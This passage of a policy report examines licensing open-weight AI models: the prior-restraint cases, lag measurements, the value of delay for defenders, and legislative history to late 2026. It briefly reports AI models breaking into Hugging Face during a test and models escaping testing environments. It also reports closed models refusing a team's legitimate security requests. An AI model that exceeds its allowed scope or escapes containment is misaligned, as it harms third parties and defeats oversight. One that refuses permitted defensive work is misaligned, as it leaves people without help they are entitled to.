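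The government tried to use a national-security exception in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The justices gave separate reasons, and Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

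Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking could do irreparable damage, since nobody can recall the copies. It is harder to show that the damage is direct or immediate, because someone must first download the model, get past its refusals and choose a target. By early October, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

In 1979 the government did win such an order, against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The trial judge reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would curtail its rights, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to nuclear war. Advocates of licensing make much the same argument about weights. But the decision has little authority, because the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The case also shows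 how quickly an order against one publisher loses its purpose once somebody else publishes the same thing.

All three disputes concerned orders or threatened orders against particular publications. A licensing scheme instead requires everyone within its scope to ask permission. The Supreme Court has allowed some such schemes, and its leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked basic protections. Under the ruling, a censor must quickly approve a film or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is unprotected and a judge must rule promptly.

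In 1988 the Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that let its mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks for almost any reason, and it let the newspaper sue without first applying for a permit. In 2002 it upheld Chicago's permit requirement for park events of more than fifty people. It did not require Freedman's procedures, because the city was managing the use of its parks and did not examine what anyone planned to say, but it still required standards definite enough for a court to review.

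*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025) applies these cases to model licensing. Alex Mark wrote the paper under the supervision of Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team presents it as a starting point for further work. The paper classes approval before release as an administrative prior restraint, and argues that such a scheme can be constitutional if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. Mark thinks a scheme might need less than that if its safety tests are content-neutral, because testing for dangerous abilities is closer to regulating conduct than to censorship.

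### Content or function?

Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, sorts restrictions into those based on viewpoint, those based on content but neutral between viewpoints, and those that apply regardless of content. Refusing a licence to models that criticise the president would be viewpoint-based and almost certainly void. Refusing one because a model explains how to make a biological weapon, whatever its politics, could count as content-based. A rule covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations applies regardless of content.

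Legislators could set a compute threshold, which is content-neutral but matches danger poorly, so critics can call it badly tailored. They could instead test models for dangerous answers, which fits the danger better but requires looking at what the model writes. Mark concedes that a court might treat such a test as content-based. Salib and colleagues disagree, because they argue that the law restricts weights for what they enable people to do. Corley's case supports them, though the DVD program unlocked discs without anyone reading its output, while instructions for a weapon work only if someone reads them.

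What the government must prove depends on how the court resolves these questions:

| The court's finding | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| The First Amendment does not cover the weights | A rational link between the law and a legitimate purpose |
| It covers them, and the law targets what they do | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary |
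| It covers them, and the law targets what they express | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| The government wants an order against one publication | On Justice Stewart's test, near-certain, direct and irreparable damage |

Lawyers call the second standard intermediate scrutiny and the third strict scrutiny. A licensing law may also have to meet Freedman's procedural requirements.

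### Evidence of danger

Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about the evidence of risk and how closely the law is tailored to it. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce them directly, as Atkinson and colleagues note. In 2024 a developer could have quoted the NTIA's own finding of insufficient evidence. By late 2026 the government had better evidence from its testing centre's results on GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but those results measure what the model can do, not attacks that people have carried out with it. A judge could also ask whether blocking one American release would help if people could download an equally capable foreign model.

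Mark finds support for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to designated foreign terrorist groups, without proof that either of the two groups in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark reasons that dangerous weights, like training, free such groups from some of the limits on their resources. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a developer that posts weights for everyone isn't coordinating with any group. The ban in *Holder* covered help that people coordinated with a known group and left them free to speak independently.

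The Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok decision may help the government more. The Court upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. It applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's predictions about how China might use Americans' data. A government with classified test results might expect similar deference, at least if the law is neutral about content. But TikTok users could still post the same videos elsewhere, while a developer that can offer only hosted access cannot give researchers an equivalent to the weights.

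Paradis wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at language models, but he does not think every such law would fail. He notes that the government has sometimes met that standard in national-security cases. His disagreement with Rozenshtein would therefore matter most for broad laws based on vague fears. A licence limited to models that can help novices build biological weapons might survive under either view.

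### Two statutes

Two hypothetical statutes show how much the drafting matters. Congress would have to pass either one, because no agency clearly has the power to create a general licence. Mark explains that courts now expect explicit authorisation from Congress before an agency decides major economic and political questions. The same doctrine could hinder the Commerce Department if it tried to license publication by rewriting its export rules.

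| | Discretionary licence | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any "powerful" model | Models whose altered versions give novices serious help with biological weapons, beyond what public sources offer |
| Ground for refusal | Release is "not in the public interest" | Test results above a published limit |
| Time to decide | No limit | 30 days, after which the developer may publish |
| Who must go to court | The developer | The government, within 10 days of objecting |
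| Time for a ruling | No limit | 60 days |
| Hosted access during review | Forbidden | Allowed, with safeguards |

The discretionary licence would almost certainly fail if weights are speech. An official could cite the "public interest" to refuse a release for any reason, including dislike of the developer, or could block it by never answering. The Ninth Circuit found the same faults in Bernstein's case. A developer could probably challenge the law without applying for a licence, as the Ohio newspaper did. Even Salib and colleagues, who think most safety laws would survive, say that a state could not reject every application unread or deliberately set standards that no model could meet. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment would not stop this licence, but administrative law would still forbid arbitrary refusals.

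Suppose a developer files its test results on 1 March under the narrow rule. The government has until 31 March to object and until 10 April to sue, and the court must rule by 9 June, so the developer waits at most 100 days. In 1971 the Supreme Court approved a scheme for imported photographs that gave customs officers 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 days to decide. The narrow rule gives the government 40 days to go to court, but testing a model takes longer than looking at a photograph, so a court might accept the difference.

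Which side must go to court matters more for open weights than for most licences. In a 1990 case about licences for sex shops, the lead opinion allowed Dallas to leave the shops to sue, partly because an owner whose livelihood depends on a licence has a strong incentive to do so. A nonprofit that earns nothing from a release may give up instead. On this point, Anthropic's draft, which would make the government persuade a court before blocking a model, is legally safer than the July FRONTIER text, which leaves the developer to request a hearing.

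One weak point of the narrow rule is that regulators would want to keep the test questions secret, but a developer needs to know the standard it must meet. The law could require regulators to publish the limit and the scoring method, and let a judge examine the questions in private. Publishing nothing would be much harder to defend. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration has not released the framework it uses to review models, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

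The other weakness appears after the ruling. If the government loses on 9 June and the developer publishes that afternoon, an appeal is pointless. But a law that keeps the weights private until every appeal ends could turn the 100 days into two years. An automatic pause of perhaps 14 days would give an appeals court time to decide whether the case justifies a longer one.

Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The comparison above supports this. Protections such as deadlines and a burden of proof would somewhat limit the government's freedom to act, but without them a single ruling that weights are speech could void the scheme and let developers publish any weights held back under it. The protections would also limit delay and over-cautious refusals even if courts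 decided that weights are not speech.

### Reports and tests

Rules that require information instead of permission avoid the prior-restraint problem, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts were long lenient towards rules requiring businesses to disclose facts. According to an article in Lawfare, that leniency has become less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices about their services.

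A duty to report a model's training compute or test scores is fairly safe, because it concerns facts about a commercial product. A duty to publish an opinion, such as an essay on the model's effects on society, would be more open to challenge. Confidential filings to an agency should be easier to defend than public statements, since the developer does not have to give its customers the government's message. But a court could treat the reporting duty as a licence if the law forbids publication until officials accept the report as complete and sets no deadline for them to do so.

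## Can one country's rule work if others keep publishing?

A national licence binds only developers its courts can reach, and capable weights now come from several countries. Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish from China and Mistral from France, and someone in Ohio can download their models as easily as American ones. Critics conclude that licensing is futile, because a strict country would give up the benefits of its own open releases and still face most of the danger.

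*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) applied this reasoning to Anthropic's restricted model in June. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) adds that a ban would give a few American firms a legally protected market. Some critics also expect developers to leave a country with strict rules. No country requires a licence yet, so nobody knows how many laboratories would move, but customers can switch to foreign models even if no laboratory does. Two US House committees found that American companies already choose Chinese open-weight models because no American one matches them on price and performance. A licence that slowed American releases would probably lead more companies to do the same.

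How much of this is right depends on how far foreign open models trail the leaders, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over several years. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64. The lag grows until a better open model appears, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

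The lag in hacking ability looks longer. The research group Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in mid-October. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The lag also includes the weeks since GLM-5.3's release, and the same comparison would have given about five months on the day Z.ai published the weights. K3.1 Pro's weights came out after Epoch's measurement.

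It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. It found that GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by four to seven months, whereas leading open-weight models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

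All these figures may understate closed laboratories' lead. Raschka notes that these laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones.

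### What a domestic rule still does

These measurements compare open models with closed ones, but a licence for weights would restrain American open releases, so the relevant comparison is between those releases and the best foreign weights. The American releases are currently behind. Amazon published Ergo, which scored 323, on 1 December, four weeks after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Refusing Ergo a licence would not have kept any new general ability from anyone, though a model with a lower overall score can still be better at something dangerous. The futility argument is sound in a case like this, and a rule that exempted models no more dangerous than those already public would have let Ergo through.

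The argument is much weaker for the closed models at the frontier, most of which are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in December, well above any downloadable model. If Anthropic decided to publish the weights and was refused permission, the public could not download a model that capable until someone else published an equal. The refusal might also delay that equal, because foreign laboratories would not have the weights to build on. Such a rule would rarely affect these companies, because they seldom publish their best models, but it would cover the releases for which no foreign substitute exists.

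A domestic rule can also reach foreign developers that want business customers in the country, as the EU's does. But a developer that only uploads model files and earns nothing there has little to lose by ignoring the rule.

### What is a delay of three or six months worth?

The best real example is a company's own decision. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a group of defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had more than four months, from April to late August 2026, before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model roughly comparable to Mythos Preview, although finding a vulnerability does not fix it.

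Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January that is better at finding software flaws than any model people can download. The law forbids the laboratory to publish the weights, so it gives software maintainers hosted access. They find 1,000 serious flaws in January and, from 1 February, fix 200 a month. Users take another month to install each fix. Later, a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of an equally good model.

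| Foreign equal arrives | Flaws fixed | Fixes installed | Flaws still open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 April | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| 1 July | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

If the American laboratory had published on 1 January, attackers would have faced the situation in the first row regardless of what foreign developers did. A three-month lead protects users from 200 of the flaws and a six-month lead from 800, because much of the first three months goes to finding flaws and waiting for fixes to spread. If maintainers could work faster and fix 400 flaws a month, the three-month lead would protect users from 400 flaws instead of 200.

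On both of the later dates, 200 flaws have a fix that users have not yet installed, and these may be the easiest to attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. To use a delay well, software makers therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

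Delaying the release of a model's weights has no benefit if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, and it does little to protect equipment that nobody updates. Like the 90-day rule, a delay also depends on defenders being able to use the model through a hosted service. But hosting the model can shorten its lead over foreign models, because a foreign laboratory may train its own model on the hosted model's outputs.

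### Restrictions on using foreign models

Some proposals would limit who uses foreign weights, on the assumption that developers abroad will keep publishing them. On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

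In the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report, the chairs cite Huawei as a precedent. They recall that Congress was warned about the company's network equipment in 2012 but later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They expect AI models to be harder to trace, because people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

These limits would reduce both American dependence on Chinese developers and the risk that a model behaves in ways ordinary testing misses. They would do very little to stop attackers. The chairs cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A South Korean ban on using Chinese models in banks would not have stopped that attacker.

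The burden would fall on lawful users. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model within a larger system could take six months. Both companies told investigators they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees accepted that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

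A strict infrastructure ban could also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it turned to GLM-5.2, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. The letter describes a similar case in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's own security requests. A water utility or hospital under such a ban might not have that fallback. An exception for security work would help, as would a closed or American open model that defenders could count on.

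The case for the House proposal is therefore strongest as a response to concerns about dependence or hidden behaviour in sensitive systems. It is a weak reply to the futility argument because it leaves the foreign weights just as available to criminals.

### Hosts, cloud providers and distillation

A government could instead press hosting sites to remove dangerous foreign weights, and cloud companies to stop running them for customers they cannot identify. The largest models need server hardware that few criminals own, so this would be a real obstacle for some of them. But an attacker needs to rent very little. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at its simulated network attacks at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. A purchase that small would be easy to miss, and cloud companies in other countries would sell the same service, as would some of the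 developers. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was selling access to the model before it published the weights.

Action against distillation is meant to slow the development of foreign models. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions. Stout, who recounts both statements, thinks companies that sell access to models are better placed to act than the government, because they can see payments, account creation and patterns in users' questions. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

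Trade penalties are a poor substitute. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a listed company, but not what they may download from it. Z.ai was on the list when it published GLM-5.3.

It is uncertain how much stopping distillation would widen the gap. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as doubting that distillation explains K3's performance, although OpenAI would gain from the opposite view. The dates support him because they left little time to distil Fable 5. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 was released about 9 June, five weeks before K3's launch, and Anthropic had switched it off for more than two of those weeks. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, calls K3.1 Pro a further counterexample because Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, but Moonshot could still have used answers collected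 earlier. Better defences at American companies would probably lengthen the lag somewhat, and they burden lawful users less than a ban on foreign models would.

### Agreements between governments

Only an agreement among the countries whose laboratories can train such models would fully answer the futility argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, tracks AI chips to verify compliance, and bans some research. Open weights are a side issue in this plan, because nobody could lawfully train a powerful new model to publish. The limit is very low by current standards, and even the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B would have exceeded it. MIRI concedes that the political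 will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Governments could agree on a narrower rule, such as keeping a model's weights private when an altered version would help novices build biological weapons. Members could check compliance with this rule more easily than with a limit on training, since a laboratory cannot publish a model in secret. But they could not recall the weights after detecting a breach, and a government could arrange a leak and deny responsibility. Members would also need to share their methods of testing for dangerous abilities, which they may prefer to keep secret.

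China has its own reasons to hold weights back. In July 2026, officials concerned about national security and control of the technology talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Such a restriction would achieve, without a treaty, much of what American advocates of licensing want. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's in November.

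## Why had no country enacted a licence for open weights by the end of 2026?

As of 5 December 2026, no country had a law requiring developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights. No proposal for such a law appears to have reached a vote in a national legislature. The reasons therefore have to be inferred from what lawmakers said about broader bills, what they cut from drafts and what they passed instead.

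The main obstacle changed over time. In 2023 and 2024 lawmakers had little evidence that open models were dangerous. In 2025 a new US administration promoted open models as a way to compete with China. By late 2026 the evidence of danger was much stronger, but Congress could not agree on any AI safety bill, and the leading bills treated open and closed models alike.

### Laws that stop short of a licence

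Several governments have placed duties on developers without requiring them to get permission to publish model weights. The EU requires assessment and notification. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have similar laws. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy across the United States and abroad.

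In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. As described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), both laws regulate the assessors, and neither requires a model to be approved before release.

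India came closest to a licence. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still under test. Start-ups and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. The advisory had doubtful legal force and was aimed more at services than at downloadable models.

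The US Commerce Department did require a licence for two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026, but both were closed.

### Disputed evidence

Lawmakers had official support for waiting. In 2024 the US NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 recorded similar objections, that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. But it also quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The warning applies especially to open weights, because they cannot be recalled once released.

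eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* describes a later expert report for California that agreed with Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a model's size is not enough to judge its risk. The report recommended that regulators also consider evaluations of a model's risk and its effects after release, and it called for mandatory third-party assessments.

Doubts about the evidence explain caution in 2024 better than they explain inaction in late 2026, after government testers had measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability. They also did not stop California from legislating. Judging by what lawmakers passed, uncertainty probably led them to prefer rules that produce more evidence, such as reports and tests, over rules that require an official to act on it, though few of them put it that way.

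### How Europe bargained over open source

The EU legislated earlier than Congress and on weaker evidence. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The next month GitHub, Hugging Face and several other organisations asked for lighter duties on open-source developers. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The December compromise kept the binding rules but included the partial exemption for open-source models.

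Open-source groups in Europe were therefore negotiating an exemption from a law that was likely to pass. American groups had no general AI law to seek an exemption from, so the argument in Washington was more often about whether to regulate at all.

The EU also had an alternative to licensing in its own product-safety law, which lets manufacturers assess many of their own products and gives regulators power to intervene later. That tradition may be why the Act relies on developers' own assessments, although nobody can prove it.

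US politics is probably not the whole explanation, because the EU also declined to license open weights, and it had neither a Trump administration nor an American-style fight over state law. Like the US, though, it hoped to build its own AI industry.

### Opposition from companies and open-source groups

Companies have won changes to bills that were already popular. California's SB 53 passed an Assembly committee by 10 votes to 0. Legislators then amended it "to address opposition concerns", according to a later Assembly analysis. The final law also lacks the yearly outside audits that an earlier version would have required.

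The largest campaign for open weights came in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) described renewed interest in a ban and warned that it would be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had already considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software in 2025.

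On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories conceded that altered copies are hard to trace, but argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The number of signatories had reached 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

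Many signatories of the open-weights letter had money at stake. The early ones included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Companies that sell computing power gain when customers can run models themselves.

Some opponents had a smaller commercial stake. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would leave foreign models available to everyone else while making it harder for American researchers to examine them. It says an association of 200 small companies also lobbied against limits on Chinese models.

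No ban followed the letter. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in October that the American response consisted of technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchasing and support for domestic open models. The letter may have helped prevent a ban, but so may the difficulty of enforcing one. The letter was a response to restrictions the administration might impose, mainly on Chinese models, and no licensing bill was close to a vote at the time.

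Industry opposition is a weaker explanation for the failure to pass any frontier AI law, because the industry is divided. In August 2025, backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Willison reports that in July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. OpenAI has also asked Congress to require testing before deployment.

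### China and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

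The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and told agencies to improve access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. It also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

A licence for weights would have contradicted the plan. The plan did not bind Congress, but if the president had vetoed a licensing bill, overriding him would have taken two-thirds of both chambers. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal still introduced their testing bill two months after the plan, but it did not get a vote. The plan probably discouraged other Republicans from going further, though there is no public record of anyone abandoning a licensing bill because of it.

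Republican leaders have repeatedly cited competition with China in debates over AI rules. In November 2025 Trump demanded a single federal standard, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its edge over China. A moratorium is much broader than a licence for open weights, but an opponent could make the same argument against a licence.

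Concern about China cannot be the original cause, because the licensing proposals had stalled before DeepSeek's release. By then, Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework had gone 16 months without becoming a bill, and the Center for AI Policy's draft had no sponsor. Concern about China also made American open models look valuable and Chinese ones look threatening, and in 2026 it led to both talk of restrictions and arguments against them.

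The administration does accept some control over releases. It restricted Anthropic's two models and asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This suggests that he objects less to stopping a release than to a law prescribing when and how the government does so.

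### The fight over state laws

Many Republicans and technology companies want federal AI rules to override, or preempt, state ones. Government Technology reported that Trump's 2025 spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The idea returned in June 2026 in the Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports objections from three groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption.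 NetChoice, which represents technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

The sponsors therefore faced opposition from advocates of regulation, who thought the draft gave up too much state power for too little protection, and from companies, which wanted lighter audits. Trahan's later version would leave stronger state laws in place. That may be why Obernolte has not formally joined it, although he could also object to the power it would create to block models.

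Preemption helps explain why Congress passed nothing, but not why the states passed no licence. California, New York and Illinois were free to try licensing and chose reporting duties instead.

### Incidents that involved closed models

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). An analysis for the California Assembly cites a Politico report that two models, one of them unreleased, took 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

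*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Newsom's office later argued for stronger state rules, citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments.

These incidents increased support for AI regulation, but not much for licensing open weights. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running under OpenAI's control, and nobody had published the weights of the unreleased one. A rule that applied only when a developer published weights would not have prevented the attack. Lawmakers responding to it had more reason to propose outside testing, incident reports and shutdown powers for every frontier model, whether or not its developer intended to publish the weights.

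Most of the 2026 bills cover open releases along with all others, which makes it harder to tell how much support a licence for open weights alone would have had. A senator who voted for MONITOR would be voting to license open releases, but perhaps only because the bill would license all releases.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

The most promising federal effort in the autumn was a bill that Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were drafting with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. Negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft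 would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block models.

On 9 September Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, made her concerns public. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the dispute as being over how far the bill should go. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to replace state laws. According to Roll Call, she had commented on earlier versions but was not part of the negotiations by mid-September.

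Republicans had their own doubts. Trump was calling the alarm about AI a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected that word but still wanted industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it".

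Congress also had little time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a solution to be ready for a vote in that work period and pointed to other priorities. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut".

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

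Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

The senators attributed the breakdown to disagreement and lack of time. Trump's opposition probably made compromise less attractive to Republicans, and Democrats probably saw little point in giving up state laws for a weak federal one. Open weights are a much less likely cause, because the public arguments were about the strength of the standard, the role of industry and the fate of state laws. A bill limited to open weights might have avoided some of those disputes, but the July coalition would have opposed it and it would have conflicted with the Action Plan.

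### The November elections and Newsom's report

Any bill that has not passed when the Congress elected on 3 November convenes in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Schiff introduced MONITOR only a month before that date, so he was probably preparing for the next Congress. Cruz's committee could still act in December, but the full Senate and the House would then have to pass the same text within weeks.

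California may move sooner. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from state agencies, which had consulted four outside experts. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

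That is a considerable change for the governor who vetoed SB 1047. His office attributes it to the recent incidents and to Washington's reliance on voluntary commitments. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

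The announcement does not propose a licence for open weights, but the details of a bill could create one. If a model had to pass independent testing before release, the testers would in effect decide whether a developer could publish its weights. The recommendations would also require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models. That could revive the dispute over SB 1047 unless legislators limit the requirement to copies the developer controls, as Wiener eventually did.
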